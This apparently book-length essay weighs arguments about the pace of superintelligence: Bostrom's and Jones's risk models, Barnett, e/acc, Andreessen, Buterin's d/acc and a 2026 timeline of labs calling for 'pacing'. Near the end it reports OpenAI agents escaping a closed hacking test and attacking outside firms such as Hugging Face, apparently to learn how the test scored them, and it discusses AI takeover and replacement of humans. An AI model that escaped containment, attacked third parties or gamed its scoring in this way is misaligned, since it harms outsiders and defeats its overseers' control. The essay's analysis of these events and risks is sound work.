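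The reader who found the misprint tested how much a mixture would matter by supposing that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. With a 20% starting risk that falls by 10% a year, the wait rises from eight months to eleven years. Each person's expected remaining life falls from 1,120 years to about 1,008, while the risk of extinction at launch drops from 19% to about 6%. Waiting reduces life expectancy so little because the gain in safety makes up for most of the extra deaths. Since such a small sacrifice changes the recommended wait this much, the recommendation is not very firm.

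Another objection is about fairness. Because the model adds up expected years, it gives the same score to a 97% chance that everyone dies and a plan that certainly kills 97% of people and gives the rest 1,400 years. Most people would find the plan monstrous. Bostrom replied that he had never called a 97% risk acceptable, only shown that building superintelligence would raise life expectancy if the risk were below that level. He added that deliberately killing people may differ morally from letting a technology develop, even when the numbers are the same. But this reply also limits what his surgery comparison can justify, because patients choose an operation for themselves, while a launch would impose the risk on everyone, including people who had refused.

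Yudkowsky and Soares make the same complaint about consent, saying they know of nobody who has asked sick and dying people whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure. They also reject the assumption that only superintelligence can save those people. Gene therapies and cancer vaccines are advancing without it, and narrow AI tools could speed them up. For people who will die too soon to benefit, they suggest preserving the brain until medicine can restore it, since an AI able to make people immortal could probably revive a well-preserved brain.

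Bostrom accepts that better longevity medicine would make a longer wait reasonable, but he has practical doubts. Longevity research has moved slowly, and hardly anyone uses current preservation methods, although he thinks there is a decent chance they already work. His paper tests what happens if the death rate falls steeply when AGI arrives, even before anyone launches it. With AGI five years away and a 20% starting risk, the best pause grows from 3.6 months to 1.3 years. But he never estimates how likely such medical progress is, even though the deaths it might prevent are the largest harm he attributes to waiting.

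Some possible outcomes are also worse than death. One commenter feared that a few powerful people with firm control of an AI could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If such futures are likely enough, a bad launch could do far more harm than any of these models account for.

### How much risk would economic growth justify?

The promise of superintelligence includes wealth as well as health. The economist Charles Jones asked how much extinction risk society should accept for the wealth alone. In the basic model from Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI makes consumption grow at a rate *g* each year and has a constant yearly chance δ of killing everyone. Society decides how many years, *T*, to use it before stopping for good. After *T* years, the chance of being alive is e^(−δ*T*) and consumption *c* is e^(*gT*) times what it was. The best *T* is the one that makes

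e^(−δ*T*) × *u*(*c*)

as large as possible, where *u* is the well-being that a person gets from a given level of consumption. Another year of AI adds to *u* but lowers the chance that anyone is there to enjoy it. The two effects balance when

*u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g* / δ

where *u*′(*c*) is the extra well-being from one more unit of consumption. The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years' worth of consumption. It rises as people get richer, because more goods add less and less to their lives while life itself becomes more precious. Society should use AI until that value reaches *g*/δ and then stop.

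For illustration, Jones assumes 10% annual growth and a 1% annual risk of extinction. That growth rate is far above normal, and many economists doubt AI could deliver it. He also assumes that a year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption. The answer then depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value.

| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
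|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Society would then accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. When γ is 2, well-being has an upper limit. With Jones's numbers, even unlimited wealth would make life only about one-sixth better than today, so no economic gain could justify a one-off extinction risk above about 14%. Economists have not settled on a value for γ, and few people have experienced being 55 times richer, so evidence from ordinary incomes may not apply.

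The answer is also very sensitive to the yearly risk. If δ is 2% instead of 1%, *g*/δ falls to 5, below the starting value of 6. Society should then never use the AI, whichever row of the table is right.

As Bostrom summarises Jones's work, people should tolerate much more total risk if AI also lowers death rates. This is because an extra century of life can add a great deal to a person's well-being, while extra consumption may add little once they are very wealthy. The case for taking large risks therefore depends much more on AI curing ageing than on it making people rich, although company leaders often promise both together.

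In Jones's basic model, the yearly danger never falls, so waiting doesn't make AI safer. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended the model to let society pause while safety improves. After Houlden corrected an error in the code in August 2025, a pause turned out to be the best choice for some settings. In both the extended model and Bostrom's, some waiting is often worthwhile once waiting makes AI safer.

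### Can anyone predict the long run?

Total utilitarians could dismiss most of these sums because they think the enormous future outweighs everyone alive today. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, objects that only short-term effects are predictable enough to guide policy. The post put him at odds with many other effective altruists.

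Barnett argues that even experts with plenty of data disagree about what a housing policy will do over the next twenty or thirty years, and that nobody would accept a devastating war because someone had calculated that it would bring benefits over the next billion years. He thinks people are right to reject such arguments, for reasons that have nothing to do with selfishness, and he sees no reason to treat AI differently. In his view, faster AI would bring cures and prosperity to people now alive, whereas nobody can predict how delay would affect the distant future.

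The obvious reply is that extinction is an exception because it is permanent, while most effects of a policy fade or become impossible to trace. One of Bostrom's critics on LessWrong similarly argued that governments cannot plan far ahead because the future is hard to predict, but they know they will have no country if everyone in it is dead. People can know that extinction would prevent anything humanity might do in a million years without being able to predict what that would be.

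Barnett accepts this for an asteroid that sterilises the Earth, but not for AI. Machines capable of killing everyone would presumably survive, build their own civilisation and perhaps spread through space. Eight billion people would have died and humanity would have been replaced, but intelligent life from Earth would still have a future. He concludes that the eight billion deaths should be weighed against the lives that faster AI could save, without adding an astronomical number of lost future lives to the deaths.

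The disagreement is then about how valuable the machines' civilisation would be. If the machines had no experiences, or spent the galaxy's resources on something pointless, replacing humanity with them would lose nearly all the future value at stake in Bostrom's 2003 argument. Barnett calls the doubt about machine consciousness confused, because he sees no reason why only biological brains could have moral value. But conscious machines could still suffer or want worthless things, so their survival doesn't guarantee a good future. And someone who says the distant future is unpredictable can hardly be confident that the machines' future would be about as good as the human one.

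Barnett has a better point about permanence. Anyone who argues for delay on long-run grounds has to show that it changes the eventual outcome, not only when it arrives. Waiting ten years and then running the same risk would save nobody in the long run, so the risk of extinction is a reason to delay only if the extra time makes extinction less likely. Barnett doubts that it would, because he thinks society learned to make aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia safe by using them widely, not by halting their development. Yudkowsky would answer that people can learn from a plane crash because it leaves most of them alive, whereas a failure with superintelligence could kill everyone.

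The short-term benefits are forecasts too. No earlier technology has cured ageing, and Barnett himself stresses that new treatments need laboratories, factories and hospitals as well as intelligence. Deaths from a delay are predictable only if the cures would otherwise have arrived as forecast.

Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points but would reject a ten-year delay that cut it by one. The break-even calculation supports both choices if only the living count. He says that nearly a billion people would die during the ten years, but at the present rate it would be about 620 million. That is still more than 7% of the people now alive, far too many deaths to justify a one-point reduction in risk on a person-affecting view. A total utilitarian who expected the reduction to last would readily accept the ten-year delay.

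### The quantities in dispute

The argument from the cost of delay can therefore support either side. Which side it supports depends partly on the chance that a superintelligence launched now would be a catastrophe, and on how much a year of delay would reduce that chance. The harm from that delay depends on how many of the people who die during the year a superintelligence would have saved, and on how much longer and better their lives would have been. The answer also depends on the ethical question of how much weight to give people who don't yet exist.

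Only the current death rate is known with any precision. Estimates of the risk range from very low (Barnett) to near certainty (Yudkowsky and Soares). There is even less evidence about how much a year of delay would reduce the risk, though this often matters more than the size of the risk. If delay makes superintelligence no safer, it only adds deaths, and the only choice left is whether to build superintelligence at all. But if a year of delay would take even one percentage point off a 20% risk, waiting is better for people alive today as well as for their descendants.

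## Why do accelerationists expect a good outcome without central control?

Barnett trusts society to make AI safe by using it widely, much as it did with aeroplanes. Effective accelerationists, or e/accs, have a more ambitious theory. They think evolution and free markets already move civilisation towards more intelligence and better use of energy, and that anyone who tries to direct this centrally will make it worse. The movement's best-known founder is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who runs the computer hardware company Extropic and posts online as Beff Jezos.

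### The founding argument

Under his pseudonym, Verdon published the reasoning in 2022 as a list of rough points, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. It goes roughly like this:

1. When energy flows through matter, the matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more of that energy and gives it off as heat. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation. Jezos concludes that the universe strongly favours futures in which matter captures more free energy, meaning energy that can do useful work.
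2. Living things are good at capturing free energy, and more copies of them capture more of it. Evolution is therefore a special case of the same process.
3. Intelligence speeds the process up, because a clever organism can spot patterns and find new resources within its own lifetime.
4. Companies and states are like larger organisms. In a market they compete for resources, which go to those that are useful to civilisation as a whole. Capitalism is therefore a form of intelligence, an idea Jezos traces to the philosopher Nick Land.
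5. Central planners can't do as well, because they know too little and because they reduce the variety that the system needs in order to adapt.
6. People should therefore help the process along and follow the "will of the universe" towards bigger and smarter civilisations that use more energy.

Jezos describes e/acc as "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process". Some of the claims could be right even if others are wrong. His claims about markets, for instance, don't depend on the physics.

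### What the physics can predict

England built on a relation that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999. It compares the chance of a process with the chance of the same process running backwards:

P(forwards) / P(backwards) = e^*S*

Here *S* is the entropy that the process adds to its surroundings, in units of Boltzmann's constant. When a billiard ball rolls to a stop, friction turns its energy into heat. If the ball had a third of a joule of energy, *S* is about 8 × 10¹⁹ at room temperature, so nobody will ever see the cloth cool down and set the ball rolling again.

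England extended this to compare two possible futures of a system that exchanges heat with its surroundings and also receives useful energy from outside. A dish of bacteria that someone keeps shaking is one example. In *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on LessWrong, the writer explains what decides whether such a system is more likely to go from state A to state B or to state C. The logarithm of P(A→B) / P(A→C) is a sum of four terms, and B does better if:

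- it is closer to thermal equilibrium than C
- it could turn back into A more easily than C could, which usually counts against complex structures
- the system turns more work into heat on the way there
- the amount of heat varies less between one path and another.

Jezos relies only on the heat term. Suppose that term favours B by 5, while the other three together favour C by 8. The total is −3, so B is about 20 times less likely than C (e³ ≈ 20), even though it gives off more heat.

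The LessWrong writer thinks England's derivation is correct but predicts very little about life. If a tree and its soil were sealed in a bubble that only light and heat could cross, sunlight would turn into heat whether it landed on leaves or on bare earth. The tree would hardly change the total heat produced, and it would eventually die and rot. The Earth would likewise radiate away the Sun's energy with or without life. Mercury, which is smaller but much closer to the Sun, receives about as much total sunlight as the Earth and has no life. The universe as a whole doesn't meet England's conditions, since nothing known outside it supplies energy.

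Absorbing more light doesn't require life. A defender of e/acc could point out that a forest absorbs more light than pale sand, but so would black paint. Whether a planet develops life depends on the details of its chemistry, and England's equation can't predict the outcome without them. His work may help explain how life can arise in some conditions, but it can't show that civilisation will keep growing, let alone that advanced AI will turn out well.

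### From what happens to what should happen

Even if the universe did favour growth, people would still need a reason to want what it favours. The LessWrong writer points out that nature also "preferred" a high infant death rate, and people rightly fought it. One reader of Jezos's post imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the will of the universe is for her body to feed younger living things.

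It is also odd to urge people to follow a law of nature, since no one can choose whether to obey a law like gravity. If people can slow AI down, then the tendency towards faster growth isn't that kind of law, and e/accs have to explain why people should go along with it.

Their best reply is to start from a value and use the physics only to decide how to pursue it. Many people think that life and intelligence are precious and want them to last. If civilisations that stop growing tend to die out or lose to others, anyone with that value has a reason to want growth. Jezos argues along these lines when he says that life must find energy beyond the solar system to maintain itself. This position is reasonable, but people who also want humans to survive, or to suffer less, can't assume that growth serves those goals too.

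### What competition rewards

Jezos's argument against central control is stronger than his argument from physics. He argues that planners rely on crude models of an economy too complicated to predict, and that information gets worse as it travels up a hierarchy. He thinks even total surveillance wouldn't solve this, because the planners couldn't make sense of what they saw. He also argues that corruption at the top damages everything below it.

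These are good reasons not to let a ministry decide which AI products people need, but weaker reasons to oppose a simple limit, such as a rule against releasing a system that fails a safety test. Officials can enforce that rule without predicting the whole economy, though they still need a test that works.

To show why variety matters, Jezos cites the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that the average fitness of a population rises in proportion to how much fitness varies within it. Suppose companies growing at 2% a year make up half of an economy and companies growing at 10% make up the other half. The average growth rate is 6%. Because the faster companies gain a larger share, the average at first rises by about 0.16 percentage points a year, which is the variance (0.04² = 0.0016). If a planner made every company grow at 6%, the variance would be zero and the average would stay at 6%.

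However, "fitness" here means only growth, and the sum comes out the same whatever the reason for that growth. The fast-growing companies might sell better medicines, or they might sell more addictive apps and leave other people to bear the damage. Natural selection likewise produced both parental love and wasps whose young eat caterpillars alive.

Markets have an advantage over evolution, since customers can refuse a bad deal. Competition therefore serves people fairly well as long as they have money and can judge what they buy. It's much less clear that this would hold if AI systems ran the companies, did the work and made most of the purchases.

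Jezos also expects competition to favour conscious minds over "zombie" superintelligences, which would be capable but have no inner life. He thinks people needn't worry about such machines because consciousness appears once intelligence reaches a certain scale. Evolution produced conscious animals, which is some evidence that consciousness is useful or at least comes with useful brains. But machines may reach the same abilities by another route. Programs already beat every human at chess, and few people believe they feel anything. If consciousness took extra energy and added no ability, competition would favour machines without it.

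### Andreessen's argument from markets

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose allies have since gained influence in Washington, reaches similar conclusions with little appeal to physics. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. He says populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, so only technology can keep growth going. He lists Beff Jezos first among the movement's "patron saints".

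Like Jezos, he calls the market a form of intelligence, but he relies on the economist Friedrich Hayek. Hayek argued that useful knowledge is scattered among millions of people and no planner can collect it. Prices convey some of this knowledge. If a mine closes and the price of copper rises, manufacturers who can easily switch to aluminium will do so without knowing anything about the mine.

Andreessen adds that most of the benefit goes to the public, citing economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators capture only about 2% of the value their technology creates. If AI follows the same pattern, its makers could become extremely rich and everyone else would still receive almost all of the gains. But the estimate is an average across past innovations and doesn't show that any particular technology does more good than harm.

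He also makes the most aggressive version of the argument against delay, calling deaths that AI would have prevented, had it been built, "a form of murder". He doesn't try to estimate how much danger a delay would remove. By his standard, rushing out a system that killed people would also be a form of murder.

The usual objection to leaving technology to markets is that prices leave out some harms. In an invented example, a new AI system would be worth $100 billion to society, and its maker would keep $2 billion of that. The system also has a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion of damage, so the expected damage is $200 billion, twice the benefit. But if the company would go bankrupt after losing $50 billion, its own expected loss is only $0.5 billion. It therefore expects to gain $1.5 billion and releases the system.

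In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Michael Nielsen (2023) regards safety as a public good. Everyone benefits from it, including those who don't pay, so profit-seeking companies supply too little. He compares this with carbon emissions, which companies have little reason to cut unless they must pay for them.

Andreessen could reply that governments ignore harms too, since officials get blamed for an accident but rarely for a cure that never arrived. His main example is nuclear power. In 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 American plants by 2000, and Andreessen thinks excessive caution stopped the country from building them and kept it dependent on dirtier energy. This is a good reason to count the harms of delay alongside those of haste, much as a carbon price tries to account for the harms of pollution. But such accounting doesn't help much with extinction, since no company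 could pay for the damage and no one would survive to be compensated.

The manifesto offers only assurances that people could control a superintelligence. Andreessen writes that the combination of markets and technology may be "the most pro-human thing there is", and that "All the machines work for us." In a later podcast, *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025), he says AI is best understood as code. But developers train modern AI systems on huge amounts of data rather than writing them line by line like ordinary programs, and they often can't predict what a system will do.

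### Should humans make way for better minds?

Andreessen hopes for a population of 50 billion humans or more. Jezos writes that e/acc has no particular loyalty to biological life. He counts himself among the movement's "post-humanists", who expect intelligence to move into machines in order to spread to the stars. He compares attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. He adds that humans would never have existed if every earlier species had feared what might evolve from it.

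That may be true, but the Neanderthals still went extinct. A person can be glad that evolution produced humans and still not want to be replaced by whatever comes next.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, also expects AI to succeed humanity. He argues from four premises: no single authority speaks for humanity, researchers will work out how intelligence operates, they won't stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power. He thinks people can choose to see these beings as their offspring and be proud of them. Someone could accept all four premises and still think succession would be a disaster, because the premises only concern whether it will happen. The first premise is also partly a matter of choice, since governments have sometimes agreed to restrict a dangerous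 technology.

A person can welcome AI successors to humanity without being an accelerationist. Dan Faggella, who founded the AI research firm Emerj, would accept only a "worthy successor", a mind so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. He wants such a mind to be conscious and to keep developing new abilities. Since an AI could easily lack these qualities, his view gives people reason to be careful about what they build, and he favours international coordination over a race.

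Whether such an outcome would be benevolent depends on whose interests count. It could be good for the humans alive at the time if the change were slow and voluntary, for example if people lived long, happy lives and chose to have few children. If the machines killed everyone, it would be terrible for those people, however splendid the civilisation that followed. Fortune (2023) reported that Vitalik Buterin, who founded the blockchain platform Ethereum, worried that humans could end up as the pets of machines. That outcome would fall in between, because people might be comfortable but would have no say in their own lives.

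Someone who cares about all minds equally might accept the replacement of humans if their successors' lives were much better. But Jezos measures a civilisation's success by how much energy it captures and what it can do with that energy, not by its members' welfare, so a civilisation of miserable or unconscious machines could score very highly.

### Defensive acceleration

Buterin is an optimist about technology who thinks e/acc ignores which technologies arrive first. In late 2023 he published an essay arguing for what he calls d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, without giving a central authority more power. The "d" stands for several words, including defensive, decentralised and democratic. According to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, both people who wanted to speed AI up and people who wanted to slow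 it down praised the essay.

Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, illustrates this with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Cheap sensors detect the virus in people's breath, buildings filter their air, and laboratories everywhere can make a vaccine from open instructions. The disease dies out without an imposed lockdown because about 60% of people wear a mask when their sensor beeps and stay at home if they test positive. If filtering cut the average number of people each patient infects from 3 to 1.5, and 60% of patients then infected nobody, the average would fall to 0.6 and the outbreak would shrink.

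He thinks free societies do best where defence is easy, as in Switzerland. Where attack is easy, a society with no central control faces a constant risk of catastrophe until somebody offers protection and takes over permanently. This is his main objection to e/acc. Avoiding central control may prevent one dictatorship, but it leaves in place the conditions that lead to another, and it doesn't protect humans as a whole from losing power to AI.

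Faster progress could also end the competition that Jezos values. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that if AI improves faster than exponentially, the leader's advantage grows. If one company is a year behind another and the ability of their systems doubles every year, the leader's system is always twice as good. But if ability grows as 1 / (10 − *t*), where *t* is the time in years, the leader's system is only 1.2 times as good after five years, twice as good after nine and 11 times as good after 9.9, so a market with many rivals could become a monopoly within months.

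Buterin doesn't want to stop progress either. He argues that technology and growth have been very good for people, so delay means losing large benefits, and that whoever cheats on a slowdown gets ahead. He grants that slowing down can work for a while, as it has with nuclear weapons, but thinks that in general "the only way out is forward". He also distrusts central authorities because they can be the source of the danger. For instance, he suspects that government-funded research may have caused Covid.

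The criticism that troubled him most came from people who work on AI safety. They argued that if AGI is three years away and superintelligence three years after that, there is no time to build all these defences. He replied by proposing two ways to slow the dangerous part down.

One measure Buterin proposes is legal liability. Users would pay for the harm they cause with AI, and the companies that build or run the systems would share the responsibility when users can't pay. He would also consider making owners liable if an AI hijacks their poorly secured equipment, which would give everyone a reason to improve security. Liability addresses part of the problem in the $20 trillion example, but a company still can't pay for damage that exceeds its resources. Buterin admits that liability also wouldn't restrain armies, which he thinks are the most likely to cause a catastrophe.

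If liability isn't enough, he would prepare a "soft pause" that could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Each industrial AI chip would need new approval every week from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The bodies could only approve all the chips together, so no government could exempt its own army. The pause wouldn't affect laptops or phones.

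The design prevents favouritism but still concentrates a lot of power, because all three bodies must approve and any one of them could shut down most of the world's AI by refusing. The pause would also be temporary. Buterin expects that what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years, so he wants people to use the extra time to build lasting defences.

### Buterin against Verdon

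Buterin and Verdon debated thermodynamics, open-source AI, autonomous agents and whether to slow down in a16z crypto's podcast *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), first released on 25 March. Andreessen's venture capital firm reposted it on 9 April as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?*. a16z crypto presents their main disagreement as whether anyone can steer acceleration at all.

Verdon's strongest point against d/acc comes from his case against planners. Somebody has to decide which technologies count as defensive, and many can be used for defense or attack. A program that finds security flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. Once an authority can switch off most of the world's computing, the most ruthless people have a strong incentive to take control of that authority. Verdon still argues from physics as well as markets. Hsu's interview with him, *Beff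 Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, covers the movement's physics for more than twenty minutes.

Buterin can reply that steering doesn't require a planner who gets every case right. Better air filters and harder-to-hack software are clearly more useful for defence than for attack, and private donors can pay for them without banning anything. He has since spoken of "sanctuary technology", which is meant to keep people safe without taking away their freedom (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026, *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*). This reply to Verdon works well for air filters but less well for the chip-approval scheme, which would need international bodies that people trust far more than most institutions now.

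Verdon doesn't rule out every kind of policy. In a debate with Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, he agreed that people should improve institutions but thought it was far too early, according to *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*. Leahy asked how anyone would know when the time had come. The post, which mostly sides with Verdon, suggests acting when an AI that is supposed to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft hacks its own computer instead. A trigger like this keeps "not yet" from becoming a permanent excuse, but it works only if the first serious warning comes while people can still respond.

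The blogger Zvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thinks much of the dispute is about how capable AI will become. Opponents of an open letter that called for slower AI development want AI to advance quickly, he says, but they imagine change that is fast only by historical standards. If AI turns out to be another very useful technology, markets and courts may cope. If it soon surpasses humans at everything, he thinks some group of people will have to choose a path on which humanity survives. He accepts that giving a group this power is dangerous, and concludes that people should work out the best way to do it.

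### An accelerationist case for slowing down

Some accelerationists now favour a slower pace because they think it will get them to their goal sooner. Venkatesh Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, summarises this as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI." The line adapts a military saying, which means that people who move deliberately make fewer mistakes and so finish earlier.

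Going slowly could produce advanced AI sooner if racing were likely enough to provoke a ban. Suppose racing would produce a certain system in five years, but with a 50% chance of an accident that leads governments to ban the work for ten years. The average wait is then ten years. If a slower programme takes seven years and has a 10% chance of causing such a ban, its average wait is eight years. Racing would still be faster if its chance of causing the ban were less than 30%. The history of nuclear power fits this argument at least as well as it fits Andreessen's, because the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did a great deal to turn the public against the technology.

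Society may also be unable to use new technology as quickly as AI companies can produce it. If AI designs more drugs than hospitals can test, designing them twice as fast won't cure anyone sooner. Accelerationists who dislike pacing can answer that better AI might speed up testing too, and that people will only find the delays by trying to go faster. They can also object that nobody knows the right pace and that a committee would probably set it too slow. But racing companies don't know the right pace either, and each has a reason to go faster than it would if its rivals slowed down.

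## Why did the heads of AI companies go from promising abundance to asking for a slower pace?

By the end of 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for limits on a race that their companies were leading. Both men had spent the previous two years describing how well that race could end. Neither has taken back those promises, but both had changed their minds about how fast AI should be developed.

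### What they promised

In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei predicted that powerful AI would let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in the 5 to 10 years after it arrived, enough to defeat most diseases and perhaps double the human lifespan. Two years later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years", now counting from the present. He also expects much faster economic growth and a revival of democracy. His motive is partly personal. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

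Sam Altman's "The Gentle Singularity" followed in June 2025. Altman wrote that the takeoff had already started, and that it would feel gentle because people get used to each marvel before the next. He expected AI to produce new insights in 2026, robots to do useful work in the physical world perhaps a year later, and intelligence and energy to become abundant in the 2030s. Even in that essay, he wanted developers to solve alignment before they made superintelligence cheap and widely available. Altman (2026) again predicted "widespread flourishing" in *Our principles*, published in April, but added that it was "not guaranteed".

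Neither company had ever claimed that the work was safe. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's leaders wrote that they were building superintelligence anyway because they expected it to lead to a much better world. They also thought that trying to stop it would itself be risky and difficult, because building it costs less every year and more groups can afford to try.

### The race to the top

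Anthropic's founders thought AI was dangerous but started another company to build it, so they needed a further argument. Amodei calls their reasoning the "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that he thinks developers' choices largely determine the chance of disaster, while some people imagine it is fixed, as in a roll of dice. In his view, it therefore matters who the developers are and how they work. A careful company can publish safety methods for others to copy and attract talented people whom its rivals also want.

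His example comes from recruiting. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few conversations the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He is relying on memory and names no cases, but the mechanism is plausible because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers.

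Amodei denies that the phrase means rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. But he admits to what he calls a real tension, which is that a leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards but also speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this admission as the main objection. He argues that Anthropic is racing towards both better safety practices and superintelligence, and that its example draws rivals into both races. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's practices far from good enough. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can influence its rivals from second place.

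The dispute depends on how much Anthropic's presence in the race makes everyone hurry and how much it leads rivals to copy its safety practices. Nobody has measured either effect. Roger Dearnaley, in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), supposed that things would go right about 80% of the time if Anthropic built superintelligence quickly and 60% of the time if a rival did. If Anthropic has an even chance of finishing first, staying in the race gives a 70% chance of a good outcome, and leaving gives 60%. But if its presence makes everyone hurry, and this lowers both the 80% and the 60% by more than ten percentage points, the world would be better off without Anthropic in the race. If rivals copy its safety practices instead, the 60% goes up and the case for staying gets stronger.

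### January to July 2026

On 26 January Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", a 20,000-word essay about the dangers of AI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, found the essay's remedies more interesting than its warnings. Amodei wrote that AI might be only a year or two from building its own next generation without human help, but he still thought it unrealistic to stop the technology or even to slow it down substantially.

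That position became harder to hold over the next few months. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) recounts the events. In April Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly twenty years. On 4 June the company became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a way to pause AI development worldwide, and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared governments with Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

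Then, in July, a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped a closed test of their hacking skills and attacked outside companies. (Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own.) One of the victims was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nobody had told the agents to attack it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated in August and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, apparently to learn how the test was scoring them. The attacks hurt no one and did little economic damage.

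On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". By the end of the day it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both signed, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI soon endorsed the statement.

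The letter, which Mowshowitz reprinted in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, opens by promising a "dramatically better future" and then warns that companies may be close to automating AI research. The signatories wanted Washington to back international work on technical and political tools that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They did not yet ask anyone to slow down, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as something to use if a slowdown becomes necessary. An employee who was happy with the current speed could therefore sign. The long list of signatories shows wide support for being able to slow down, but it is much weaker evidence of how many of them wanted to do so that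 summer.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Fortune (2026) reported that the incidents had alarmed many researchers inside the companies, and cited a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when asked specifically about people losing control of AI. The second answer can't sensibly be higher than the first, since losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster. Researchers clearly took the danger seriously, but their exact percentages deserve little weight.

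Amodei published his September essay a few days later. In it, he called for companies to improve their models more slowly, and said two things had convinced him.

The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building the next AI. He feared that this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. (How far progress really has sped up is a matter for the record of predictions.)

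The second was the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei described the agents as acting like a fanatically devoted collective, with some sacrificing themselves for the group's success. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a group that was no better aligned but far more capable might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gave no calculation for this forecast. But he reported similar, if less severe, incidents at other companies, including his own, so he did not treat the attack as one company's mistake.

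He proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Every leading AI company gives a team of outside evaluators roughly the access that its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need the government's help, because some agreements of this kind between competitors are legally difficult.
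3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that they keep to it.

He uses "pacing" to mean that companies keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and that outsiders confirm they have done so.

In 2023, more than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause, but Amodei still thinks a pause then made little sense. He always asked what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so using them to study the dangers of advanced AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models, he says, offer almost endless insight into what goes wrong. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them even an extra year or two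 before models reach critical levels of ability.

This is close to Bostrom's advice to hurry to AGI and then be cautious, and it helps explain the reversal. Amodei still believes AI will bring the cures, but he thinks a year of delay now improves safety more than it used to. Dearnaley says Amodei has repeatedly put the chance of disaster at roughly 15–25%. If it is 20%, and disaster means everyone dies, then by the same break-even calculation as before, a two-year delay is worthwhile for people alive today if it removes a little over one percentage point of the risk. Amodei expects such a delay to remove much more than that.

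He also wants extra time so that the public can debate how to use AI and have a say in it. His argument about 2023 is weaker here, because that use of the time never depended on how capable the models were. The governments he compares with Treebeard could have done a good deal with three more years.

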